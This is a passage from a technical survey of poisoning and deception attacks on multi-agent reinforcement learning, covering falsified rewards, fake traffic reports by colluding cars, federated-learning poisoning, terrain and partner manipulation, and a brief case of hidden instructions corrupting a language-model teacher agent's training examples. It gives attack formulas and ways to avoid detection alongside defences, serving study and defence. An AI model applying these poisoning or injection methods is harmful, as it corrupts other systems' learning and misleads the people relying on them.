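This method works only if the target's reward is above the lowest possible reward. Suppose the designer of a rock-paper-scissors game wants one player always to choose rock and the other always to choose paper. The first player then loses every round, and the designer cannot make any other choice look worse than losing. Ma and colleagues solve this with rewards that change over time. At first, the designer reduces the penalty for losing with rock, so that the alternatives can look worse. Later, the rewards for all outcomes move towards those for a loss by the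 first player, but the first player's reward for rock stays slightly higher than for the alternatives. In one version, after 1,000 rounds the first player gets −0.75 for rock against paper and −0.87 for anything else against paper. After 10 million rounds, these rewards are −0.96 and −0.98.

If the advantage of the target shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$, softening the losses requires changes that total about $T^{3/4}$. The players also depart from the target at most on the order of $T^{3/4}$ times, because each departure adds less regret and more of them fit within a total regret of $\sqrt{T}$. Both totals still grow more slowly than $T$, but the players take longer to adopt the target choices. In the simulation with the rewards above, they made those choices in 34% of 10,000 rounds and 88% of 10 million.

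Rewards like −0.87 would look odd in a game where players only win, lose or tie. The designer can avoid them by reporting wins and losses at random, in proportions that give the right average. This worked almost as well, with 35% and 88% of rounds on target. Checking the range of each reward would not reveal the corruption, although players who compared results might notice rounds that were reported as wins for both.

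### One deceived agent

The designer in these examples can change every player's rewards. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, ask what an attacker can do by falsifying the rewards of only one agent. In their games, actions are quantities rather than choices from a list. One example is Cournot competition, in which $n$ firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firm $i$'s profit is

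$$u_i(x) = x_i\Big(a - b\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j\Big) - c\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is its output and $c$ its cost per unit. After each round a firm learns its own profit and nothing else. It may not even know that it has competitors.

The theory covers strongly monotone games. If $v_i(x)$ is the slope of agent $i$'s payoff with respect to its own action, such a game satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i' - x_i)^{\top}\big(v_i(x') - v_i(x)\big) \le -\beta\,\lVert x' - x\rVert^2$$

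for some $\beta > 0$ and all joint actions $x$ and $x'$. In particular, each agent's payoff has a single peak for any given actions by the others. The game also has exactly one Nash equilibrium $x^*$, and there are algorithms that lead the agents to it even though each sees only its own payoffs.

The attacker picks a victim $k$ and a shift $\delta$. It shows the victim the payoff

$$\tilde u_k(x_k, x_{-k}) = u_k(x_k + \delta, x_{-k}) - u_k(\mathrm{BR}_k, x_{-k}) + u_k(\mathrm{BR}_k - \delta, x_{-k}),$$

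where $\mathrm{BR}_k$ is the victim's true best reply to what the others are doing. The first term moves the peak of the payoff curve from $\mathrm{BR}_k$ to $\mathrm{BR}_k - \delta$. The other two adjust the height of the curve so that the false payoff at the new peak equals the true payoff there. The attacker therefore changes nothing once the victim has learned the new best reply.

The simulations by Yao and colleagues use $a = 10$, $b = 0.05$ and $c = 1$. With ten firms, each produces 16.4 units at the equilibrium and earns 13.4. Suppose the attacker sets $\delta = -10$ to make one firm produce 10 units more than its best reply. If the other nine firms stay at 16.4, the victim would earn 8.4 by producing 26.4. The attacker does not change that profit, but reports a profit of 3.4 instead of 13.4 when the victim produces 16.4. The victim learns to produce more, which lowers the price for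 everyone.

The other nine firms receive accurate profit figures, from which they now learn to produce less. As they cut back, the victim expands further. Production settles at 34.5 units for the victim and 14.5 for each of the others. At that point every firm sees its true profit, and the attacker no longer has to alter any figures. The victim earns 25.1, almost twice as much as before, because its competitors produce less. Each of the others earns 10.6, about a fifth less, although the attacker never altered their data. Total profit falls from 134 to 120.

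Yao and colleagues' main theorem generalises this in two parts. It assumes that the victim's payoff is smooth enough (its curvature changes at a rate of at most $L$) and that the shift is smaller than $\beta/L$. The altered game is then still strongly monotone, so any algorithm that finds the equilibrium of such games will find the new one, $\tilde x^*$. The first part guarantees a minimum distance from the true equilibrium:

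$$\lVert \tilde x^* - x^*\rVert \ge \frac{\beta\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sup \rho(H)}.$$

Here $H$ is the matrix that shows how each agent's slope changes with every agent's action, $\rho(H)$ measures its size, and the supremum is its largest value on the line between the two equilibria. The second part limits the expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} |c_t|\Big] \le C_0\, T^{\,1 - \frac{p\alpha}{p+1}},$$

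where $c_t$ is the change to the victim's payoff in round $t$. The numbers $\alpha$ and $p$ describe how fast the algorithm converges without an attack: the average of $\lVert x^{(t)} - x^*\rVert^p$ shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-p\alpha}$.

The attacker must know the victim's payoff function and see everyone's actions before it sets the false payoff. The size of the shift the theorem allows depends on the game. In Cournot competition, $L$ is zero, so the shift can be any size. In a Tullock contest, where competitors spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize, the allowed shift shrinks as the number of competitors grows.

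### Why fast learners are cheap to attack

The attacker corrupts rewards only while the agents are away from the new equilibrium, which fast learners reach sooner. In the Cournot example, the false part of the victim's profit is the difference between its output and its shifted best reply.

Yao and colleagues derive the general bound by separating likely from unlikely events in round $t$. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and $p\alpha$, the agents are probably within a distance of order $t^{-\gamma/p}$ of the new equilibrium, and the cost is at most proportional to that distance. With probability at most $t^{\gamma - p\alpha}$ they are further away, and the cost may be as large as a constant. Both contributions shrink at the same rate when $\gamma = p^2\alpha/(p+1)$, which gives an expected cost of order $t^{-p\alpha/(p+1)}$ for the round. Summing over $T$ rounds gives the exponent in the theorem.

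Yao and colleagues examine two algorithms, both with $p = 2$. MD-SCB, by Ba and colleagues, has $\alpha = 1/4$, so the total cost is at most of order

$$T^{\,1 - \frac{2 \times 1/4}{3}} = T^{5/6}.$$

For the older and slower MAMD, by Bravo and colleagues, $\alpha = 1/6$ and the bound is

$$T^{\,1 - \frac{2 \times 1/6}{3}} = T^{8/9}.$$

If the number of rounds grows a millionfold, the bound on the average cost per round falls by a factor of 10 for MD-SCB but by less than 5 for MAMD. The true costs may be lower. The average distance is at most the root of the average squared distance, so here it shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-\alpha}$. In Cournot competition, the cost of a round is at most proportional to the distance, so the bounds on the total cost become $T^{3/4}$ for MD-SCB and $T^{5/6}$ for MAMD.

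A designer can use the same relationship as a defence. MD-SCB's learning rate falls like $t^{-\phi}$, so with a larger $\phi$ the agents respond less to each new payoff and converge more slowly, but tolerate more false data. The table gives both bounds for the three speeds that Yao and colleagues simulate.

| Speed $\alpha$ | MD-SCB still finds the true equilibrium if total tampering grows more slowly than | The one-victim attack costs at most the order of |
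|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $T^{0.75}$ | $T^{0.83}$ |
| 0.15 | $T^{0.85}$ | $T^{0.90}$ |
| 0.05 | $T^{0.95}$ | $T^{0.97}$ |

Yao and colleagues leave open what happens between the two bounds. For Cournot competition, the simpler calculation above would close the gap, because it gives an attack cost of $T^{1-\alpha}$.

This protection greatly slows convergence. If a designer expects total tampering of order $T^{0.8}$, the best setting that Yao and colleagues derive is $\phi = 0.87$. It guarantees that the squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks like $T^{-0.13}$, while the fastest setting guarantees $T^{-0.5}$ when there is no attack. Under these guarantees, cutting the squared distance to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds with the fastest setting and about 30 million times as many with $\phi = 0.87$. The designer also has to guess the total amount of tampering in advance. For MAMD, Yao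 and colleagues could not prove the same trade-off for attacks that shift the equilibrium.

They simulated the attack on Cournot games with 10, 50 and 100 firms for about 17,500 rounds, with 20 repetitions. Without an attack, the firms approached the true equilibrium. When one firm was deceived, they stopped short of it and stayed there. The fastest version of MD-SCB required the least tampering and the slowest required the most. The pattern was the same for MAMD and for firms with different costs.

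The simulated shifts were smaller in larger games for MD-SCB, consistent with the theorem's guaranteed minimum, but showed no clear trend for MAMD. For ten firms and a shift of 10, that minimum is less than 2, while in the exact solution above the equilibrium moves 19 units. This exact distance hardly changes with the number of firms as long as the victim can move freely. But a firm pushed to produce less cannot go below zero, and at the original equilibrium each of 100 firms produces only 1.8 units, which may partly explain the smaller shifts.

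Deceiving more firms gives the attacker more control over where the group ends up. When the attacker deceives one firm in the Cournot game, that firm's output always changes a lot, and each other firm's output changes a little in the opposite direction. An attacker who deceives all the firms can produce any pattern of changes, and the attack on each firm stays within the same bound. To make all ten firms produce one unit more, for example, the attacker has to raise every firm's best reply by 5.5 units, because each firm's expansion gives the others a reason to cut back. Yao and colleagues also prove a much larger minimum shift for attacks on many firms, but deceiving one firm can already cause a large shift, so the main gain from deceiving more seems to be control over its direction.

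### When false rewards are not enough

An attacker who can change every agent's rewards can still fail. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker that sits between the agents and their environment and wants the agents to follow a particular policy in every state. It can change the rewards before they reach the agents, or the agents' actions before they reach the environment. For example, if an agent chooses to turn left and the attacker changes the action to a right turn, the agent wrongly attributes the result to turning left.

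An attacker who can set false rewards to any value can always attack efficiently by changing only rewards. Liu and Lai therefore restrict false rewards to the normal range, from 0 to 1, as an attacker might to avoid detection. They then construct a two-step game in which the attacker wants both agents to defect at both steps but cannot achieve this efficiently by changing only rewards.

At the first step, mutual defection earns each agent 0.2 and leads with probability 0.9 to a poor state, where mutual defection earns each agent 0.1. Otherwise it leads to a good state, where mutual defection earns each agent 0.9. If either agent cooperates at the first step, the probabilities are reversed. Agents that obey the attacker by defecting at both steps each expect $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.38$. An agent that cooperates at the first step and then defects expects $0.1 \times 0.1 +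 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ from the second step alone. Even if the attacker cuts the reward for cooperating to zero, disobeying earns 0.44 more.

To close the gap, the attacker has to change the rewards agents receive when they obey. For instance, it could lower the reward in the good state from 0.9 to 0.35. But obedient agents also reach that state in one episode out of ten, so the attacker would have to keep changing their rewards indefinitely, by an average of only 0.055 per agent per episode. Liu and Lai prove that no attack based only on the current state and actions can avoid ongoing changes of this kind.

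Changing only the actions can fail for a simpler reason. In a game with one state, suppose both agents earn 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker again wants mutual defection, but replacing actions can't make the agents earn less than the 0.1 they get from it. To make defection look better than cooperation, the attacker would have to keep giving the agents better outcomes whenever they defected.

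The combination avoids both problems. When an agent departs from the target, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of zero, so departing earns nothing and no longer leads to better states. In the two-step game, an agent that tries to cooperate at the first step now expects 0.18 instead of 0.38. The attacker does not need to know the game in advance, as long as the target behaviour always has a positive expected reward. If each agent's regret is at most $\mathcal{R}(T)$ and $R_{\min}$ is the smallest expected reward for the target behaviour, the expected total cost for $m$ agents is at most $2m\mathcal{R}(T)/R_{\min}$.

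Liu and Lai also give conditions under which changing only rewards or only actions is enough. Changing rewards works if the rewards for the target are high enough that the attacker can penalize an agent for deviating from it by more than the agent could later gain. Changing actions works if every state has some joint action that is worse than the target for all agents, which the attacker can substitute when an agent deviates. In simulations of the two-step game with 10 million episodes, only the combined attack was efficient when the target was to defect everywhere. All three attacks were efficient when the target was to defect only in the good state and cooperate elsewhere.

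These failures do not contradict Yao and colleagues' theorem, because the assumptions differ.

| | Yao and colleagues | Liu and Lai's failure with false rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Game | One situation repeated, with a single equilibrium | Several states, and actions that affect which comes next |
| What the attacker wants | A stable outcome away from the true equilibrium | A particular policy in every state |
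| False rewards | Any value | Only values in the normal range |
| Agents whose rewards the attacker can change | One | All |

Yao and colleagues' attacker chooses a shift that makes the new outcome stable without changing the payoffs at that outcome. Liu and Lai's attacker must accept the policy it is given, even if that policy leads to bad states.

A result for single learners helps to explain the difference. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider environments in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. There, an attacker can succeed with little corruption of the rewards if it can make the target policy strictly better than every alternative, in every state the target visits, without changing the target's own rewards. If the target remains worse than some alternative even under the attacker's best choice of false rewards, at least one standard algorithm resists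 any attack that uses little corruption. They prove that a quadratic programme can determine which case applies.

They also count a tie as resistant, but their analysis of ties assumes that the false rewards stay fixed. The rock-paper-scissors designer faces such a tie because, without changing the target's rewards, it can make the alternatives as bad as the target but no worse. It breaks the tie by varying the rewards over time, using a bonus that gradually shrinks. A shrinking bonus could not make up the fixed gap of 0.44 in Liu and Lai's game. Keeping rewards in their normal range therefore offers little protection in a simple repeated game, but it can stop an attack when actions have later consequences.

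### Agents that pool their results

In a cooperative bandit problem, several agents repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards and share their results. If the delivery robots pooled their travel times, for example, none of them would have to test every route. When one agent's rewards are corrupted, the others learn from the false rewards directly, whereas in Yao and colleagues' games they react to the victim's behaviour but never see its false payoffs. Each agent accurately reports the rewards it receives, unlike participants that send false messages of their own.

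*Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the CO-UCB algorithm, in which each agent chooses the option with the highest plausible average reward, given everyone's results. This rule keeps the group trying options it knows little about. The attacker falsifies one agent's rewards to steer the whole group toward a target option. Whenever that agent chooses a different option, the attacker lowers the reward enough to keep the option's pooled average clearly below the target's. All the agents then come to prefer the target, even if it is the worst option.

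With $K$ options, the attacker's total change to the rewards is of order $K \log T$, however many agents there are. The false rewards may have to be extreme, though, because one agent's reports must outweigh everyone else's. Suppose 20 agents each try an option for the first time and receive 0.9. To lower the pooled average to 0.4, the attacker has to give its victim a reward of −9.1. If rewards had to stay between 0 and 1, the victim's report could lower the average only to 0.855. With such a limit, which Zuo and colleagues do not impose, an attacker would probably have to corrupt many more agents.

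A shared team reward gives an attacker an even more direct route. Choi, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe simulated four-legged robots that learn to walk to a target. Each robot normally earns at most 1 point per step, plus 1 for reaching the target. An attacker adds a cube to the arena, and whenever any robot touches it, all ten receive 100 points. This should teach the whole team to look for the cube instead of walking properly, but Choi, Cho and Lee have not yet published measurements.

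Pooling can also make the attack harder if the agents have different options. Suppose one robot can use the bridge, the tunnel or the ring road, and another only the bridge or the tunnel. The attacker wants the first robot to take the slow ring road. The second robot can't take that road, so it keeps using the bridge and the tunnel and reporting good results. The attacker has to keep falsifying those results for as long as the robots share them. Zuo and colleagues prove that the total amount of falsification needed in such a case grows in proportion to $T$.

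An attacker may therefore settle for keeping as many agents as possible away from their best options. Even this can be impossible for some pairs of agents. Suppose the first robot can use only the bridge or the tunnel, and the second only the tunnel or the ring road. To keep the first robot off the bridge, the attacker would have to push it into the tunnel. The second robot would then learn from the first robot's good results that the tunnel is its own best route. In general, two agents conflict in this way if one of them has no options left once both agents' best options are ruled out.

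Zuo and colleagues give a method that finds a group of agents without such conflicts that is at least 63% as large as the largest possible one. The attacker then needs to corrupt at most one agent for each option it wants to discredit. They tested the method on 20 agents, each with 5 of 20 options, over 100,000 rounds. It caused larger average losses than attacks that did not select agents in this way, while the average amount of corruption per round approached zero. An attacker that did not know which options were best had to corrupt rewards more at the start, because it first had to inflate the rewards of neglected options so that the agents would try them all.

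## Falsifying the state that the agents observe

An attacker who cannot change the agents' rewards can still falsify the state that the agents associate with each reward. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge that is clear on half of all days. Crossing earns 5 points when the bridge is clear and 0 when it is blocked, while the ring road always earns 3. A robot that knows whether the bridge is clear crosses on clear days, takes the ring road on the others and averages 4 points. If an attacker marks the bridge as clear every day but leaves the rewards unchanged, a learning robot finds that crossing earns only 2.5 points on average. It learns to take the ring road every day and averages 3 points.

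Here the false map has poisoned what the robot learned. If the robot had already finished learning, the same map would only be a false input at run time. The robot would cross the bridge every day and average 2.5 until somebody corrected the map.

### Phantom cars at the traffic lights

*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) studies drivers who lie to get green lights. The simulated traffic lights decide which directions get a green light based on how many cars report being nearby. The lights have already finished learning, so the drivers deceive them at run time. Earlier work had examined how an attacker could cause delays, but this paper seems to be the first to consider a group of drivers who want to save themselves time.

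Each colluding car carries several digital certificates, so it can pass as several cars. It observes the time, the junction ahead, the number of cars in each approaching lane and how many of those cars belong to the group. It then claims to be some number of cars between 0 and 10. The colluders do not know the lights' policy, and learn by trial and error which reports bring a green light. They all receive the same reward,

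$$r_t = -\frac{1}{|C_t|}\sum_{i \in C_t}\left(w_i^{t} - w_i^{t-\tau}\right),$$

where $C_t$ is the set of colluding cars still on the road, $w_i^t$ is the total time car $i$ has spent waiting up to time $t$, and $\tau$ is the time since the last report. Because the reward depends on the whole group's waiting time, a car gains nothing by taking a green light from two partners on the crossing road.

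The cars share one neural network, which turns the traffic situation into a general description. Each car also has its own network that interprets this description for its route. To coordinate, a car averages the outputs of the other colluders heading for the same junction and uses the result as a message when it chooses its report. Averaging lets it handle any number of colluders.

Qu and colleagues used a map of Monaco with 30 junctions controlled by traffic lights. Of 493 cars, 30 chosen at random colluded. They trained for about 3,000 simulated episodes. The researchers repeated the experiment with five different groups. The table gives averages in seconds per car.

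| What the 30 cars report | Their waiting time | Their travel time | Other cars' waiting time | Other cars' travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car each (honest) | 15.33 | 83.3 | 25.3 | 121.8 |
| A random number | 3.11 | 71.0 | 34.7 | 131.0 |
| Always ten cars each | 1.95 | 69.8 | 37.6 | 134.6 |
| Learned reports, no shared network or messages | 1.68 | 69.6 | 32.9 | 130.0 |
| Learned reports, with both | 1.15 | 69.1 | 40.9 | 138.1 |

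With the full method, the colluders cut their waiting time by 92.5%, while the other cars waited about 62% longer. The 30 colluders saved a combined seven minutes or so of travel time, and the other 463 cars lost a combined two hours or so. The harm to others varied a lot across the five trials, and in one of them the other cars waited slightly less than when everyone was honest.

Most of the colluders' gain comes from lying rather than from coordinating the lies. Cars that learned their reports separately, without the shared network or messages, achieved 96% of the coordinated cars' saving in waiting time. Cars that always claimed to be ten cars achieved 94%. The coordinated cars did better than the separate ones in all five trials, so the advantage is probably real, but it amounts to about half a second per trip. The separate cars could still see how many colluders were nearby and appear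 to have kept the shared reward, so they were not completely independent.

### Why the gain per car fell

Qu and colleagues also compared groups of different sizes. Each car saved 19.0 seconds of travel time in a group of 5 but only 13.9 seconds in a group of 30, although the group's total saving rose from 95 to 416 seconds. The obvious explanation is that colluders compete with each other, since those who reach a junction from different directions want different lights to turn green.

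The detailed results point to another cause. The colluders waited about as long in the group of 5 (1.0 second each) as in the group of 30 (0.9), but if they had been honest, they would have waited 20.0 seconds each in the group of 5 and only 14.8 in the group of 30. The cars that joined later had less waiting time to save. Qu and colleagues used a single random seed for this comparison, and each smaller group was part of the larger ones, so the decline may only reflect which cars happened to come first. Thirty colluders spread over thirty junctions may rarely have competed with one another. Competition must limit the gains of larger groups at some point, because a junction cannot give every direction a green light at once.

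Qu and colleagues suggest stricter certificates, detectors for unusual reports and lights that resist false information, but did not test them. They also recommend updating the lights' policy often, because the colluders needed about 1,000 episodes to learn an effective attack, which they estimate would take at least a year on real roads. Frequent updates would do little against cars that always claim to be ten cars, since that takes no learning. Limiting the size of the lie helps more, but when each car could claim to be at most three, the colluders' waiting time still fell from 14.8 to 6.1 seconds.

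### A single attacker in 2026

Five years later, *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) showed that one attacker can do considerable damage alone. The simulation modelled a real junction in Cologne, again with lights that had finished learning. The lights receive the queue length and the first car's waiting time for each of eight lanes. The attacker sees these figures only for its own road, along with the lights' current signals, and can only exaggerate that road's queues.

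The attacker trains a rough copy of the lights' policy on what it sees and uses the copy to choose its false reports. The copy predicts the lights' decisions correctly 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a copy trained on data from all four roads. When the attacker could add up to 20 invented cars per lane, the average waiting time rose from about 5 seconds to 15 or 16.

An attacker that knew nothing about the lights raised the average to about 17 seconds by always reporting the longest possible queue, while random exaggeration raised it to only 10 seconds. An attacker with full access to the lights' neural network did no better than 17 seconds when it could only exaggerate its own queues, but raised the average to about 56 seconds without that restriction. What the attacker could falsify therefore mattered far more than its knowledge of the lights, which fits the success of the Monaco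 cars that always claimed to be ten. The trained copy is useful mainly because it lets the attacker choose between causing general disruption and getting its own road through faster.

Saleh and colleagues assume that the one attacker is either a compromised device that reports the whole queue for its road or a transmitter that invents many cars. They do not claim that a single certified car could pass as 20, and they leave countermeasures to later work. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) presents a detector for invented cars, including ones that simulate a traffic jam, and *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) deals with detecting false data in route planning.

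### Making teammates see different things

The phantom cars all push the lights towards the same mistake, but a team can also fail because its members' observations are inconsistent with each other. Andam and colleagues tested this on trained teams in 22 simulated environments: ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six in which robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and six battles in the game StarCraft. The attacker makes small changes to what the agents observe but never sees their actions, rewards or policies.

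In one version, the attacker can read the observations before changing them. It trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from those of its $n-1$ teammates, written $o_{-i}$. It then looks for the changes $\delta$ that make the observations hardest to predict from one another:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i}) - (o_i+\delta_i)\right\rVert^2,$$

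with no single number changed by more than a limit $\epsilon$. If the agents normally agree on which enemy is weakest, for instance, each may now see a different one as weakest and attack it alone.

In the other version, the attacker cannot read anything. It adds a fixed pattern to each agent's observations, chosen so that any two agents' patterns are perpendicular. For three agents with four observed numbers each, the patterns could be $(+,+,+,+)$, $(+,-,+,-)$ and $(+,+,-,-)$, each multiplied by $\epsilon$. Any two agents' numbers then shift in the same direction in two positions and in opposite directions in the other two.

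The attacker could train its prediction network on observations from as few as 1,000 time steps. In six of the ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of the two attacks did as much damage as an attack that learns to imitate the agents, which also requires seeing their actions. The fixed pattern worked well in the food-gathering and warehouse tasks, but in three of the StarCraft battles it was hardly better than random noise.

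Andam and colleagues also measured how long the food-gathering teams took to finish. In the worst case, episodes became 285% longer. With the smallest changes tested, episodes ranged from 6% shorter to 34% longer than normal. The reading attacker still worked when it altered the observations of only half the team. It chose the agents whose observations were easiest to predict from their teammates', because these contained the information the team had most in common.

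They leave defences to future work. A defender might detect the attack with a prediction network like the attacker's, because observations that the attacker has made hard to predict should stand out. An attacker could respond by making smaller changes, but these would do less harm.

### Poisoned training in separate environments

A run-time deception becomes poisoning if someone trains a system on the resulting data. For example, if a city regularly retrained its traffic lights on the cars' own reports, the phantom cars would enter the training data, and the frequent updates that Qu and colleagues recommend could worsen the problem. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes a similar attack on language-model agents, which Boisvert and colleagues found in 2025. An attacker hides instructions in the environment of a "teacher" agent while it is producing training examples for a "student" agent.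 The instructions corrupt the examples, and the student learns from them without any direct contact with the attacker.

In federated reinforcement learning, agents train in separate local environments and send only the resulting policies to a central server. The server combines them into one policy and sends it back for the next round. Sharing only policies protects the participants' private data, but it also prevents the server from checking what an agent experienced.

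Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who controls what a few participants observe. An attacker might buy a device that takes part in the system, for example, and send false signals to its sensors. Their mathematical framework covers false states, actions and rewards, though their experiments falsify the rewards. The malicious participant trains on

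$$\hat r = r - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_r J}{\lVert \nabla_r J\rVert},$$

where $r$ is the sequence of true rewards and $J$ is the objective that an honest agent would try to increase. The gradient $\nabla_r J$ gives the direction in which changing the rewards raises $J$ fastest, so the attacker moves them the opposite way, by a total distance of $\epsilon$.

To do this well, the attacker needs to know how good each situation really is. In systems where agents also learn a "critic", a network that estimates future rewards, the attacker therefore trains two critics. It uses a private critic, trained on the true rewards, to guide the attack, and sends the server a public critic trained on the false rewards. This did more damage than an attack with a single critic.

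Ma and colleagues measured the average reward of the combined policy on standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. One malicious agent could poison a system of three or four agents at an attack strength of $\epsilon = 1$, and a system of 100 at $\epsilon = 100$. The attack also still worked at $\epsilon = 1$ when they increased the pole-balancing system from 4 to 100 agents and kept the share of malicious agents the same. Adding honest participants therefore offers little protection if malicious ones join in the same proportion.

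As a defence, the server can test each policy for ten episodes and weight it by the average reward it earns. In a system with one honest and one malicious agent, this recovered only part of the lost performance, and it offered little protection on Half Cheetah, a harder task in which a simulated animal learns to run. Part of the reason is that a poisoned policy can keep substantial weight. If the honest policy earns 150 and the poisoned one 50, the poisoned one still gets a quarter of the weight. The server also needs its own realistic test environment.

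A later defence limits how far one malicious agent's influence can spread. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) showed in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* that common forms of robust aggregation, including one designed for reinforcement learning, can fail when malicious agents choose the direction of their updates carefully. Their defence divides the agents into groups, trains one policy per group, and has the policies vote on each action. Suppose eight of ten policies choose "left" and two choose "right". Two malicious agents can corrupt at most two groups, so "left" still wins by at least six votes to four, but three malicious agents could force a tie.

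In tests on three control tasks, the voting system under attack earned about as much reward as an ordinary system without any attackers. Fang and colleagues did not consider attacks that alter the environment, which they regard as often impractical. Their counting argument should still apply to such attacks, because it does not depend on how a malicious agent corrupts its group. However, the argument holds only if few agents are malicious, and using more groups leaves each policy with fewer agents to learn from.

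### Changing the world that a group learns in

Participants in a federated system can report false experiences, but an attacker who can change the environment itself does not need to falsify any data. In *Poisoning the Well* (Bector, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the victims learn to find the shortest path across a grid of hilly terrain, losing one point for every step. The attacker can raise or lower each square, which changes how likely the agents are to move where they intend. It aims to make the whole group learn one particular path that was not the best in the original terrain.

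The attacker must be able to reshape the terrain and watch what the victims do, but it cannot see their policies. It changes the terrain in 15 rounds while the victims learn. Before each round, it records the last action each victim took in every square, compresses each victim's record, and averages the results into one description of the group. This description is the same size for any number of victims, so the same attack can run against groups of different sizes. Bector and colleagues compared this attack with a method that keeps a separate description of each victim.

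The experiments tested three kinds of group. In the first, each agent learned alone in its own copy of the terrain, so the agents shared only the attacker's changes. In the other two, the agents moved through the same terrain and learned one network from everyone's experience. Agents in the second kind of group received labels, which let them develop different habits, while those in the third had no labels and all learned the same behaviour.

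The main measure was accuracy, the share of squares on the target path where the agents' preferred move was the attacker's choice. For agents that learned alone, accuracy reached 100%, although the average probability of the chosen move was only about 50%. For groups without labels, accuracy was usually above 90%. Groups of 10 and 20 labelled agents were harder to steer, but accuracy still ended at about 80% or more. The method with separate descriptions worked perfectly on one victim but did worse as the group grew, apparently because the extra detail confused the attacker.

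An attack developed on three agents worked just as well on 20 agents that learned alone, but lost accuracy on larger groups that learned together. According to the conference version, it lost less accuracy when the attacker had practised on larger groups.

By the last rounds, the attacker was usually making only small changes to the terrain. This measure of effort counts only the change since the previous round, so the terrain may still have been very different from the original. Bector and colleagues tried no defence. Checking the agents' observations against the terrain would not help, because the hills are real. Comparing the terrain with an older map, if one exists, could reveal the attack.

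The experiments used groups of identical learners with fixed membership, on grids small enough for the attacker to record an action for every square. It is still unknown whether the method works on mixed groups or on agents that move continuously.

### A partner whose behaviour is the poison

An attacker who controls another agent in the environment may not need to alter the environment itself. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls the victim's partner during training. The victim observes the true state and receives its true rewards, but both depend partly on the partner's actions. The victim therefore learns a policy suited to the partner's abnormal behavior.

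In their simplest example, the partner chooses $a$ or $b$, and the victim can choose $a$, choose $b$ or do nothing. The victim gets 1 for matching the partner, 0 for a mismatch and $r$ for doing nothing. Normally the partner always chooses $a$, and so does the victim. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

If the partner chooses $a$ with probability $p$, the victim can earn $p$ by choosing $a$ or $1-p$ by choosing $b$. The larger of these is never below 0.5, so the attack is possible only if $r$ is above 0.5. Suppose $r = 0.6$ and the attacker wants doing nothing to earn the victim at least 0.05 more than either action. Then $p$ and $1-p$ can each be at most 0.55, so the partner must choose $b$ at least 45% of the time. An attacker who could edit the rewards would only have to raise $r$ to 1.05, whatever its original value.

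In larger games, merely finding out whether an attack is possible can be difficult. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method that always gives the answer. They measure the attack cost by how much the partner's policy $\pi_1$ departs from its normal policy $\pi_1^0$, and show that any successful attack satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\pi_1, \pi_1^0) \ge \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar\chi_0\rVert_\infty}{\lVert R_2\rVert_\infty + \gamma\,\lVert V\rVert_\infty}.$$

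Here $\lVert\bar\chi_0\rVert_\infty$ is the most that the victim could gain by departing from the target policy in one state while its partner behaves normally, adjusted for how often that state occurs. The other two terms are the sizes of the victim's largest reward and its largest long-term value under the target policy. The example has no future rewards, so $\gamma = 0$, and the formula gives a lower bound of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ on the attack's cost. The bound can be far below the true minimum cost, which here is 0.9 because the attack lowers the probability of $a$ by 0.45 and raises that of $b$ by the same amount.

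Mohammadi and colleagues tested their methods on a navigation task, a warehouse task where the attacker controls demand and the victim orders stock, and two games in which the agents can push each other. They measured the attack cost and, in the pushing games, how close the victim came to the target policy. In the navigation and warehouse tasks, the method that changed the partner's policy in small steps and accounted for the cost throughout had the lowest attack cost. In the pushing games, training a simulated victim alongside the attacker generally helped.

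The attack was harder when the victim accepted a near-optimal policy instead of the best one, because the target policy then had to beat the alternatives by a wider margin. It was also harder when the partner followed the attacker's policy only part of the time. Training with several partners might therefore dilute a malicious partner's influence, but Mohammadi and colleagues did not test any defence and left groups of more than two agents to future work.

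## False estimates sent to neighbouring agents

Delivery robots without a central server can learn the team's average score only from the estimates they send one another. A robot that sends false estimates can therefore mislead the others without changing their rewards, their observations or the streets they drive on.

### Learning by averaging with neighbours

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, designed the method on which much of the later work builds. In this method, consensus actor-critic learning, every agent observes the state and everyone's actions but only its own reward. Agent $i$ keeps an estimate $V(s; v^i)$ of the average return that the team can expect from state $s$, and an estimate $\bar r(s,a;\lambda^i)$ of the team's average reward for joint action $a$. Both are weighted sums of known features,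 such as the distance to the next delivery:

$$V(s; v^i) = \phi(s)^{\top} v^i, \qquad \bar r(s,a;\lambda^i) = f(s,a)^{\top}\lambda^i.$$

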